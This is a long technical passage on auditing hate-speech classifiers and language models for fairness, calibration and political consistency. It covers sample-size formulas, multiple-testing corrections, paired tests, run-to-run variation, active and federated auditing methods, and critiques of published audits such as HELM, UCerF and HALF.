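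A model can also treat groups equally and make the same mistake about all of them. Wang and Song describe a pattern in which a model penalises posts for quoting abuse, whichever group the abuse targets. Comparing results across the targeted groups won't detect this error.

Only better classification eases the arithmetical conflict without making one group worse off. If the groups have base rates of 40% and 20%, raising precision and recall from 80% to 95% for both lowers the false positive rate from 13.3% to 3.3% in the first group and from 5.0% to 1.3% in the second. The first group's rate is still more than twice the second's, but the gap falls from about 8 percentage points to 2. However, better accuracy does not guarantee ideological consistency, because the remaining mistakes can still fall mostly on one political side.

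## How many test items an audit needs

An auditor who tests fairness, calibration and ideological consistency on one set of posts can run short of data, because each property divides the set again. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 labelled posts, 1,000 about each of ten groups, and 10% of the posts about each group are hateful. That leaves only 100 hateful posts per group for measuring recall. If the classifier catches 80 of those and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 acceptable posts, the auditor has 125 flags for checking calibration in that group, or 25 in each of five equally filled confidence bins. If 80% of the flags in a bin are right, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points. Splitting the posts between a left-wing and a right-wing prompt would halve all these counts.

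### Planning for one gap

The auditor has to choose the smallest gap worth detecting, plus two probabilities. The significance level is the chance of reporting a gap when the groups don't differ, and the power is the chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size if it exists. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. To compare false positive rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of acceptable posts needed in each group is then about:

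$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 10% and 15%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680 acceptable posts per group. With only 100 per group, the auditor would detect this gap less than one time in five. Smaller gaps require many more posts, and telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,840 per group.

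*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of this formula that covers other measures, unequal groups and a tolerance. Showing that a gap exceeds a tolerance takes more posts than showing that it exists. If the true rates are 10% and 15% and the tolerance is 2 points, the auditor needs about 1,900 acceptable posts per group.

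Only posts with the relevant reference label count toward the sample size in the formula, so recall usually determines how many posts an auditor has to label. Telling a recall of 85% from one of 90% also takes about 680 posts per group, but they all have to be hateful. If 1% of posts are hateful, the auditor would have to label about 68,000 random posts per group to find that many. Collecting hateful posts separately takes much less labeling, but posts found with a keyword list or another classifier are probably easier for the audited classifier to detect than other hateful posts, which would inflate the recall estimate.

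Singh and colleagues show that an audit needs the fewest posts in total when each group's share of the sample is proportional to the standard deviation of its measurement, so equal numbers per group aren't always best. Suppose 10% of posts about one group and 1% of posts about another are hateful, and the classifier's recall is 90% for the first group and 85% for the second. Sampling equally from both would take about 85,700 random posts. Drawing 21% of the sample from the first group and 79% from the second would take about 64,100.

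### Ten groups and two framings

An audit of ten groups needs 6,800 acceptable posts by the basic calculation, plus 6,800 hateful posts to measure recall. Running all 13,600 posts under two political framings takes 27,200 queries but no extra labels.

The larger problem is the number of comparisons. Ten groups form 45 pairs, so two framings require 90 tests for the false positive rate alone. At the 5% level, the auditor should expect four or five false alarms even if the classifier treats every group identically. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This replaces the 1.96 in the formula with 3.45 and raises the requirement from 680 to about 1,600 acceptable posts per group. Comparing nine groups with one reference group instead requires only 18 tests and about 1,280 posts per group. Deciding in advance which comparisons matter is therefore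 one of the easiest ways to reduce the number of posts needed.

Other corrections are less strict. Suppose five of ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.03, and the other five give values above 0.2. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the measured one if there were no real gap.

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.005 and finds two gaps.
- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It also finds two here, and it never finds fewer than Bonferroni.
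- The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, then 0.015 and so on, and accepts everything up to the last success. It finds four.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections limit the chance of even one false alarm. Benjamini-Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee, limiting the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps. Either kind of correction has to cover every comparison the auditor makes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, enforces this by correcting across all comparisons, not just those a user might want to report.

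### Guarantees for many overlapping groups

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, offer a method that takes account of overlap between groups. It compares each group's error rate with a target, such as the overall rate, and uses the bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the test data:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test set at random, allowing repeats.
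2. For every group, calculate how much its gap changed, on a scale that adjusts for the group's size.
3. Record the largest change across all groups.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the recorded changes stay below.
5. Convert that value into a margin of error for each group.

In large samples, all the resulting bounds hold at once with 95% probability. Cherian and Candès use this kind of strict guarantee to certify that groups are treated acceptably. They use Benjamini-Hochberg to flag groups that may be treated badly, because a false flag does less damage than a false certificate. That seems right for moderation too, since auditors look more closely at a flagged group but usually stop investigating a certified one.

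The flagging method was applied to COMPAS, the reoffending tool discussed earlier, using data on 6,781 defendants grouped by combinations of race, sex and age. It was set to flag groups with false positive rates at least 5 percentage points above average, with at most 10% of flags expected to be wrong. It flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, a pattern that an audit of race alone would have missed.

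The method can't make up for a small test set. In one simulation, it certified 15% of the eligible groups with 100 test items and 71% with 1,600. In related simulations with 100 or 200 items, bounds designed to hold 90% of the time held only 81% in some cases.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) describes a "no-power" zone in which a group has too few members for a test to establish discrimination, whatever gap the auditor observes. For example, suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of acceptable posts overall. A group with fewer than 72 acceptable posts can't show a significantly lower rate, even if the classifier flags none of them. An audit should list such groups as untested, because readers will otherwise assume that those groups passed.

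### No detected gap and a small gap

A confidence interval shows which gaps are compatible with the data. For two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ acceptable posts, the usual 95% interval is:

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If an auditor measures rates of 10% in one group and 15% in another, with 680 posts per group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. With 100 posts per group, it runs from −4 to 14, so the auditor would report no significant gap even though the data are compatible with a gap of 14 points.

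Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, distinguish between finding no difference and showing that any difference is small. They gave medical cases to language models and varied only the patient's race and sex. Across 24 configurations of 17 models, none of 1,386 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. For ratings of pain severity, they also showed that every difference was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. For decisions about opioids, they describe the result of their first study as "no detected difference, not proof of none", because the study, which used six cases, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

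To show that a gap is small, the auditor reverses the burden of proof, as Singh and colleagues suggest for internal audits. The auditor assumes that the gap is at least, for example, 5 points, and rejects this only if a 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5. If both groups really have a false positive rate of 10%, the auditor needs about 620 acceptable posts per group for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under 5 points. Lowering the limit from 5 points to 2 raises this to about 3,850 per group. As with any audit standard, the auditor has to set the limit before testing starts.

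Collecting more data does not always settle a question. After finding no significant differences in their name-swap tests, Vohra and Ravikiran collected more data to see whether they could rule out an effect as large as one reported earlier. For rankings, they could rule it out in hiring but not in lending or medical triage.

Confidence intervals also help keep readers from making too much of a pass or a fail. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran a 24-billion-parameter model on the same employment records at full numerical precision and in a compressed format that companies use to save computing power. Compression reduced the gap in selection rates between women and men from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the model passed a 5-point limit it had previously failed. The compressed model also selected 54% of people instead of 45%. Whenever changing the format reversed a pass or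 a fail in their study, the confidence interval had already included the limit, so publishing the interval would have warned readers that the result could easily change.

### The same posts under two prompts

The formulas so far assume that the two sets of posts are separate. When an auditor runs the same posts under two prompts, a paired test is usually much more sensitive. Take 1,000 acceptable posts:

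| | Flagged under prompt B | Not flagged under prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged under prompt A** | 95 | 5 |
| **Not flagged under prompt A** | 25 | 875 |

The false positive rate is 10% under prompt A and 12% under prompt B. If the auditor treats the two sets of verdicts as separate samples, the interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the result is inconclusive. McNemar's test uses only the 30 posts whose verdict changed between prompts, of which 25 were flagged only under B and 5 only under A. If the prompts were equally strict, each of these posts would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in 10,000. The paired interval for the difference is 0.9 to 3.1 points.

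McNemar's test detects only a net change in strictness, so for framing stability the auditor also has to report the share of verdicts that changed (3% here). Testing attacks on the left and the right separately also helps, because opposite shifts could cancel out in the total.

Pairing takes advantage of correlation between verdicts, but other correlations can make results look more certain than they are. Suppose an auditor fills 100 sentence templates with ten names each. If verdicts on sentences from the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 sentences give only about as much information about the overall error rate as 180 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that allow for such clusters. Auditors can instead use the bootstrap and resample whole templates, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language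 Models* (2026) does with questions and their paraphrases. That paper cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Random variation between runs

A language model can give different verdicts on the same post under the same prompt. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in a medical system that makes a series of decisions about a patient. The system ran ten times on each of 16 invented cases, with nothing changed between runs. Two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions on average. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the model had no written criteria. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

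An auditor who changes a persona or a group's name and sees 9% of verdicts change may therefore have measured nothing but this background rate. But the reverse conclusion is also unsafe. If $\delta$ is the change in the probability that the classifier flags a post, the expected share of changed verdicts for that post is:

$$\text{Share changed} = \text{average background rate of the two conditions} + \delta^2$$

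Suppose a classifier flags a borderline post 50% of the time under one persona and 60% of the time under another. Repeated runs disagree 50% of the time under the first persona and 48% under the second, for an average background rate of 49%. Runs under different personas disagree 50% of the time. The ten-point difference in flagging rates therefore adds only one point to the share of changed verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that a share within the background rate is not evidence of fairness, and that the auditor has to test the direction of the changes. McNemar's test does this validly with a single run per condition.

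Repeated runs are still useful for finding the individual posts or groups that a persona affects. One reasonable design is to run each post five times under each persona, average the disagreement within the two personas to get the background rate, and compare each post's share of "hateful" verdicts between the personas. The same design works for sentences that differ only in the group they name. The background measurement and the test comparison have to use the same number of answers, because three answers have more chances to differ than two. *BiAxisBias* (2026) does this by comparing three wordings of a prompt with three identical requests.

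Some studies have repeated their audits and found that random variation was a minor problem. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) repeated an audit of multiple-choice answers and found that 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions changed. Reversing the order of the options changed 38% to 73% of answers from some of the same models. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) ran GPT-5.2 five times and found that random variation was 5 to 18 times smaller than the differences between ways of signalling a user's identity.

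Running the classifier several times on each post can also reduce the number of labelled posts needed. In the calculation for 10% and 15%, suppose that two runs disagree on 8% of the acceptable posts in each group. Averaging five runs per post would cut the requirement from about 680 to 480 posts per group, but raise the number of queries from 680 to 2,400. This is worthwhile if labels cost much more than queries. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends repeated answers or token probabilities for this purpose, but advises against lowering the model's randomness setting. In an audit, lowering it would also change the configuration being tested, and it might not make the answers consistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one commercially hosted model still gave different answers across runs at the lowest setting.

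### Choosing the most informative queries

Outside auditors usually pay for each query, and the test of commercial moderation services described earlier took more than five million. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann and colleagues try to reduce the cost by choosing each batch of queries on the basis of earlier answers. Their method, BAFA, estimates the gap between two groups in AUC, the ranking measure introduced earlier. It starts with a large pool of posts whose labels and groups the auditor already knows:

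1. Send the classifier a few posts from each group, both hateful and acceptable, and record its scores.
2. Train two small language models on the auditor's own computer to imitate those scores closely. Train one so that its gap between the groups is as large as possible and the other so that its gap is as small as possible.
3. Treat the two gaps as the ends of an interval and its midpoint as the estimate.
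4. Find the posts on which the two small models disagree most and send them to the classifier.
5. Repeat until the interval is narrow enough.

The comparison method was stratified sampling, which draws posts at random in fixed proportions from each group. The table shows how many queries each needed before the average error over 20 runs fell below a target:

| Classifier and task | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
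|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, online comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| HateBERT, online comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a favourable case. HateBERT is a small model of the same type as the imitations, and the researchers had deliberately trained it to be biased, with a gap of about 0.14. For GPT-4.1 mini, which is closer to what an auditor would face, the saving was about fivefold for the strict target and small for the loose one.

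A more serious problem is knowing when to stop querying. The researchers could count queries until the error was small because they knew the true gap. A real auditor has only the interval, and for GPT-4.1 mini it contained the true gap just 33% to 37% of the time. The misses averaged only about 0.01, but an auditor shouldn't present this interval as a 95% guarantee. BAFA also needs several hours on a powerful graphics processor for each audit. It reduces the number of queries but not the number of labelled items needed, and the pools in these tests held about 50,000 of them.

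BAFA compares two groups at a time. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) describes a method for several groups, in which the auditor sends items from different groups to the model's owner and asks which pair of groups shows the largest disparity. The auditor never sees the individual predictions, so the result depends on the owner's honesty.

### Sharing an audit between organisations

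Several organisations can also get enough data by combining their results. Biswas and colleagues designed AUDITOPUS for auditors who can't share their test items, such as hospitals with patient records. In each round, every auditor sends 300 items to the classifier and shares only four running totals: how many items it has tested from each of two groups, and how many of each the classifier flagged. Adding up everyone's totals gives the same flagging rates as one large audit. Averaging the auditors' separate estimates would not, because an auditor with few items from one group can get a very inaccurate estimate of the difference between the two groups' rates.

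An auditor secretly working for the classifier's owner could report false totals. To detect this, AUDITOPUS compares each new report with the same auditor's earlier ones, because honest auditors with unusual data would also stand out in a comparison between auditors. It checks the mix of groups and the flagging rate in each group, and finds the largest deviation $S$, measured in standard deviations and capped at 8. The report gets a weight of $1/(1+S)^2$, so a report that deviates by one standard deviation keeps a quarter of its weight, and one that deviates by eight or more keeps about 1%.

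Biswas and colleagues tested this with 20 honest auditors and between one and 19 dishonest ones, on classifiers whose true gaps all exceeded the 5-point tolerance. Without protection, the dishonest auditors made an unfair classifier pass in 97% of audits. With AUDITOPUS, this fell to 3% for a biography classifier and 26% for an online comment classifier. The remaining failures all involved true gaps of about 6 points. For the comments, the classifier with a 6-point gap passed half the time even when every auditor was honest, because the method also reduces the weight of honest reports that deviate by chance.

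The defence looks for auditors who keep adjusting their reports to cancel the honest ones, as the attackers in these experiments did. An attacker who told the same lie from the first round would look consistent. Biswas and colleagues argue that such an attacker could not respond to honest reports, but a well-chosen constant lie might still do damage. AUDITOPUS also divides the queries between auditors without reducing the total. In the comparison of comments about Christians and Muslims, the honest auditors together tested all 57,310.

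BAFA estimates only a difference in ranking, and AUDITOPUS only a difference in flagging rates. Neither was built to measure fairness, calibration and ideological consistency together. Biswas and colleagues say AUDITOPUS could be extended to recall and false positive rates if auditors know the reference labels. Auditors could in principle also share separate totals for each confidence bin and political framing, but every added category would leave fewer items in each. Neither method shows how to collect a single dataset large enough to audit fairness, calibration and stability at once, a problem Singh and colleagues raised in 2023.

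## Published audits and frameworks compared

Selvaganapathy and Nasim called for a joint audit in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, and their own study comes closest to being one. They posted a first version in August 2025, and ACL, a leading conference on language processing, published a revised version in July 2026. They compared "censored" models, which have heavy safety alignment (training meant to stop a model from producing harmful output), with "uncensored" models, which have very little. The researchers asked the models to detect explicit and implicit hate speech and gave them political personas.

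The censored models had a strict accuracy of 69.0%, compared with 64.1% for the uncensored ones, and were less influenced by personas. All the models failed on nuanced language such as irony. Performance differed between targeted groups to a degree the researchers call alarming, and the models were so overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable.

Higher accuracy doesn't mathematically require greater stability, though Selvaganapathy and Nasim emphasise an interaction between the two. If two personas lead a model to different verdicts on a post, at least one verdict is wrong, so the share of changed verdicts can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. That limit is 62% for a model with 69.0% accuracy under both personas and about 72% for one with 64.1%. When Civelli and colleagues tested hate against identity groups, 8% to 10% of verdicts differed between opposed personas, far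 below both limits.

The preprint described the censored models' resistance to personas as a limitation, but a platform that applies one policy to everyone would want that resistance. The platform would still need to test target symmetry separately.

### From safety alignment to "censorship-as-deployed"

The preprint reported 78.7% for the censored models and 64.1% for the uncensored ones, a lead of 14.6 points. The revision lowered the censored figure to 69.0% and left the uncensored figure unchanged, which cut the lead to 4.9 points. Neither abstract explains the correction. The later figures are the better ones to cite, and they show a modest advantage.

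Even the 4.9-point figure could depend on how strict accuracy counts refusals, since changing that rule shifted accuracy by almost six points in the earlier example.

The researchers also changed their explanation. In the preprint, they made the causal claim that safety alignment "acts as a strong ideological anchor". In the ACL version, they say only that higher performance is "associated with" resistance to personas, and they prefer to describe the difference as "censorship-as-deployed" rather than as an effect of safety alignment in isolation.

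Comparing two deployed models can show which kind of product does better, but not which difference between them is responsible. The models can differ in size, training data, base model and hidden instructions as well as in safety training. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers would have to test the same model with and without it, using identical prompts.

This limitation matters little to an auditor, because operators choose between finished products and an audit tests a full configuration. It matters more to developers who hoped to learn whether additional safety training would make a classifier more accurate or more stable.

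### Equal verdicts with unequal certainty

In *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can be unfair even if it answers correctly for two groups, because its confidence may be high for one group and low for the other. Their measure, UCerF, compares two versions of an item that differ only in the group they refer to.

The calculation starts from the probabilities of the $k$ possible answers. Their entropy $H$ measures how spread out they are, and $2^H$ runs from 1, when the model is certain, to $k$, when every answer is equally likely. Wang and colleagues convert this into a certainty between 0 and 1:

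$$c = \frac{k - 2^{H}}{k-1}$$

Each answer then gets a score $D$, which is $c$ if the answer is right and $-c$ if it is wrong. For versions A and B of the same item:

$$\text{UCerF} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert D_A - D_B\rvert$$

The average over all pairs is 1 for a model that treats both versions identically and 0 for the worst possible bias. One of the test sentences says that a physician complimented a nurse on "her" or "his" thoroughness, and the model has to decide whom the pronoun refers to. Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, gave these probabilities:

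| Pronoun | "Nurse" | "Physician" | Answer | Score $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her | 83.0% | 1.7% | Right | 0.897 |
| His | 38.6% | 37.1% | Right | 0.000 |

Equalized odds shows no gap here because both answers are right. UCerF is only 0.552 because the model gave the nurse nearly all the probability when the pronoun was female, but split it almost evenly when the pronoun was male. If software sampled answers from these probabilities, it would often get the male-pronoun version wrong.

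The same idea works for hate speech. Suppose a classifier gives a hateful sentence a 0.90 probability of being hateful when it attacks Christians and 0.60 when it attacks Muslims. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags both versions, so recall is equal, but UCerF is 0.71. If the operator raised the threshold to 0.7, the classifier would flag only the attack on Christians. An auditor could test sentences about Democrats and Republicans in the same way, which would extend the usual measure of target symmetry to include the classifier's confidence.

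UCerF doesn't measure calibration. Suppose a classifier gives both versions of every sentence the same verdict with 99% confidence, but 30% of its verdicts are wrong. Its UCerF is a perfect 1, although its confidence is 29 percentage points too high.

The scale is also poorly suited to moderation. A difference between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90 lowers UCerF about eight times as much as one between 0.60 and 0.51. An operator with a threshold of 0.55 would care more about the second difference, because it determines whether a post stays online. An audit could more simply report the average difference in the probability of hate and the share of pairs that fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

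Another of the physician and nurse sentences shows a similar problem. Falcon answered correctly for "him" and wrongly for "her", but with low confidence both times, so the pair scored 0.797, which rates as fairer than the pair with two right answers. Wang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they think equalized odds exaggerates a model's bias when its probabilities are nearly even. That may be reasonable for studying a model's associations, but when a classifier removes someone's post, its low confidence doesn't help that person.

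The researchers used UCerF to compare ten open models. On an older set of pronoun questions, Mistral-7B ranked fifth by equalized odds but ninth by UCerF, because it assigned high confidence to its biased mistakes. On the researchers' own harder set of 31,756 sentences, the fairest model by UCerF was Pythia-1B, which was also the least accurate, at 64.5%. They acknowledge that accuracy and fairness are separate and suggest reporting both.

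### Uncertainty about different annotators' labels

*Are you sure?* examines whether hate-speech models are more uncertain about the labels that some groups of annotators give to posts. It tests eight fine-tuned classifiers and three prompted language models on two datasets that record annotators' gender and ethnicity, and divides the annotators into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women.

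The study uses ideas from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that measure how well a prediction fits a possible label. It uses the Brier score to measure fit. For each annotator and post, the researchers calculate the Brier score against that annotator's label and subtract the score against the majority label.

The result is zero whenever the annotator agrees with the majority, however wrong or unsure the model is. If the annotator disagrees and the model gives that person's label a probability of $p$, the difference with two categories is:

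$$(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$$

For example, if two people call a post acceptable, a third calls it hateful, and the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.30, the third person's difference is 0.4 and the other two people's differences are zero. Only 4.9% of labels in one dataset and 9.7% in the other differ from the majority label, so nearly all the differences are zero.

To compare groups, the researchers sort the differences into negative, zero and positive, then measure how far each group's distribution across these categories departs from that of all annotators. The sorting discards most of the information about uncertainty. A negative difference shows only that the model gave the dissenter's label a higher probability than the majority's, and a probability of 0.51 counts the same as 0.99. The measure therefore mostly reflects how often a group's members dissent and which label the model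 rates as more likely when they do.

The study's second measure keeps the sizes of the differences. The researchers describe each annotator by the spread of their differences, sort the annotators into four clusters and check whether the clusters differ in gender and ethnicity. MuRIL, a model fine-tuned on abusive posts, had the lowest average uncertainty but the largest demographic differences between clusters, which the average alone would not have shown.

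The researchers conclude that most models are least uncertain about content that men labelled and most uncertain about content that non-white people labelled. The evidence for this is weak. For HateBERT, one of the fine-tuned classifiers, the difference from the overall mix on the first dataset was 0.00005 for white men and 0.0045 for non-white women, where zero means no difference. On the second dataset, though, non-white men had the lowest figure of the four groups. Small groups also differ more from the total by chance, and a group that supplied most of the labels can differ from it only slightly.

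The study also claims that uncertainty doesn't correlate with F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Its evidence is a t-test with p-values of 0.14 and 0.11. A t-test compares averages, so it is the wrong test for a correlation, and 11 models would be too few to rule one out.

It is still worth asking in an audit whose judgment a classifier is confident about. Calculating calibration error separately against each group's own labels, on posts that all the groups have labelled, would answer this more directly.

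### Calibration measured inside groups

Studies that measure calibration itself are more useful for a joint audit. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* scores trained toxicity classifiers on how well they rank comments, how well calibrated they are for each group, and how much error rates differ between groups at a threshold of 0.5. Every result has a bootstrap confidence interval. With standard training, the gap in calibration error reached 0.134 for comments that mention Jewish people and 0.087 for comments that mention gay or lesbian people. The study repeats the measurements with two training methods designed to improve fairness, and finds that later corrections retain the weaknesses of the training method used before them.

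This is a proper study of interaction, because it changes one part of the classifier and measures the effect on several properties. It doesn't cover politics, and a trained classifier has no prompt where a persona could be added.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* defines bias as miscalibration and measures it for each group as the largest calibration error in any confidence band, so opposite errors in different bands can't cancel out. When there are few items per band, this measure will usually be too high, because it is the largest of several noisy estimates.

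In principle, the groups could include attacks on the left and attacks on the right, each under two political prompts. A single measure would then cover calibration, targets and framing. It would still miss some instability, because a classifier could be calibrated overall under both prompts while giving the same post a probability of 0.6 under one and 0.4 under the other. An auditor would have to count the changed verdicts separately.

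Wang and Song found that low confidence didn't help to find the abuse of women that two of their models missed, which is the most practical result on how fairness and calibration interact. They also recommend checking whether different model families make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes would suggest that the models apply the same mistaken criteria for hate, while scattered ones would look more like chance.

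### A political audit of written answers

Most research on political personas leaves out calibration. Civelli and colleagues measured verdicts and agreement. *Navigating the digital spectrum* presents its hate-speech experiment as a test of sensitivity to personas, "rather than as a complete fairness audit".

Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, cover more properties, but in models that write text. They told seven models to act as a left-wing or right-wing person. They also tested fine-tuned versions of two of these models, based on data and methods from Mostagir and Reda's earlier project with a colleague, PoliTune, which used partisan social media posts. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of legitimate argument, they measured whether each model adopted the intended politics, treated political opponents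 fairly, answered truthfully and persuaded people.

The fairness test is the most relevant part. The models completed sentences about 40 invented Americans, such as a 26-year-old marketing associate in Miami, once with the person described as liberal and once as conservative. The researchers scored each set of answers by subtracting the share of negative ones from the share of positive ones and multiplying by ten, then compared the two sets. In this selection of results, negative numbers mean that the model wrote more favourably about liberals:

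| Model | Left-wing version | Original | Right-wing version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, role in prompt | −3.25 | −0.37 | +3.38 |
| Gemma 3, role in prompt | −2.00 | −0.38 | +3.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, role in prompt | −1.62 | −0.50 | +1.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | −0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 |

A gap of 3.25 would result if about a third of the answers about one side changed from positive to neutral. The original models show little favouritism, but assigning GPT-4.1 or Gemma a role in one sentence produces a lot of it. The design covers both parts of ideological consistency because it changes the framing and the target while keeping the rest of the description the same. An auditor could use it for a classifier by replacing the profiles with matched posts and the sentiment scores with verdicts.

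Korver and colleagues also examine how their measures relate to one another, which few audits do. They report correlations of 0.86 to 0.93 between favouritism and three measures of political alignment, and conclude that stronger alignment goes with more bias. That doesn't follow, because they combined left-wing and right-wing versions on scales that run from negative to positive, so the correlations mainly show that models favour the side they have been told to take. If every left-wing version scored −8 for alignment and −2 for favouritism, and every right-wing version scored +8 and +2, the correlation would be 1 even though every version was equally strongly aligned.

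Their comparison of methods found that fine-tuned models adopted the intended politics more effectively than the same models given a role in the prompt, yet showed less bias. After fine-tuning, the right-wing version of Mistral 7B answered 26.6% of multiple-choice logic questions correctly, compared with 50.6% for the original model and 25% expected from guessing among four options. An auditor who compared the two models' verdicts might therefore mistake a loss of ability for an effect of politics.

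The study does not measure calibration. It also uses other language models to grade toxicity and anger, and their grades correlated only moderately with human ratings, at 0.51 and 0.47. A classification audit avoids this problem because a classifier's verdicts need no interpretation, but it still depends on reference labels.

### HELM and its successors

Broader evaluations of language models cover more tasks, usually with less attention to any one system. HELM, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2022, was an early attempt to report many properties together. It scored models on accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. One of its tasks was deciding whether an online comment was toxic, so it covered both calibration and fairness for a moderation task. It didn't test political framing, and its separate scores can't show whether, for example, a model is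 most overconfident about the group it treats worst.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) reuses HELM's stored toxicity verdicts from 56 models on 2,000 comments, half of which mention Black people and half white people. One model, OPT-66B, flagged the two halves at rates only 0.2 percentage points apart. But its accuracy was 29.5%, and 29.4% of the comments were toxic, so it probably called almost everything toxic. AI21's J2-Large was 59.7% accurate and had a gap of 7.4 points. A model that never flagged anything would have been more accurate than both, at 70.6%, and would have had no gap.

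The paper uses these results to test methods for choosing a classifier that balances accuracy against the gap in flagging rates, which is a sensible use of old evaluation data.

Stanford's later versions of HELM are narrower, with separate leaderboards for capabilities and safety. Other researchers have made bias audits much larger. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 1.9 billion data points from 16 models, 12 tasks and three languages, produced by changing the named entity in otherwise identical contexts. An audit of that size can show whether a bias appears across tasks and prompts or only in one. Hartmann and colleagues instead reduced the number of queries, but their method measures only a gap in ranking between two groups.

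### Auditing the provider, the model and the application

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, propose a procedure instead of a set of scores. It has three layers:

- Governance audits examine the company that designs and distributes the model.
- Model audits examine the model itself after its initial training but before release.
- Application audits examine products that use the model.

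The results of an audit at one layer are used in audits at the other layers. The researchers argue that application audits alone are no longer enough, because one company usually trains a model that many others adapt, and it is unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.

An audit of a moderation classifier belongs to the application layer, but the operator can't solve every problem there. If a provider changes a model without notice or stops returning token probabilities, earlier calibration results may become useless. A governance audit could check whether the provider announces such changes and keeps old versions available.

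A model audit can't replace an application audit, because nobody knows the operator's policy text before the model is released. In Dragomir's tests, Llama 3's false positive rate depended heavily on the definition of hate speech in the prompt. A model audit could at most provide a warning, for example that a model's verdicts change easily with the wording of a prompt.

Mökander and colleagues deliberately leave out who should carry out the audits and how to make sure that someone acts on the findings. They had good reason to limit the scope of an early proposal, but accountability depends on the answers to these questions. Their framework helps an auditor decide who should answer for a problem, but the auditor must use other sources to choose test posts, tolerances and measures of interaction.

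### Weighting unfairness by harm

Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, start from the reasonable idea that bias matters more in some uses than in others. They sort nine uses of language models by the severity of the harm that bias could cause. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, recommendations and translation have a weight of 2, while news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. If $s_d$ is a model's fairness score on dataset $d$, from 0 to 1, and $w_d$ is the dataset's weight, the overall score is:

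$$\text{HALF} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d w_d\, s_d}{\sum_d w_d}$$

The researchers tested eight models on 12 datasets. Claude 4 scored highest, at 60.7, and Llama 8B lowest, at 41.6. They stress that the weights changed the ranking substantially. GPT-4.1 ranked second without weights, with a score of 60.3, but dropped several places with them, scoring 47.5.

Those unweighted scores don't match the dataset scores printed beside them. GPT-4.1's 12 dataset scores average 48.6, not the reported 60.3, and Claude's average 60.9, not 76.3. With all eight averages recalculated, weighting only swaps two pairs of neighbours in the ranking, GPT-4.1-mini with o4-mini and Llama 8B with Llama 1B. Weighting by harm may still be right in principle, but these results give little evidence that it changes which model an operator should choose.

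The results for individual uses are more informative than the overall scores. Claude's fairness score on legal cases was 0.28, which its overall score doesn't show. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.74 on one mental health dataset and 0.08 on a test of bias in medical questions. Mekky and colleagues rightly conclude that fairness in one use doesn't predict fairness in another, which is a good reason to audit a hate-speech classifier on hate speech.

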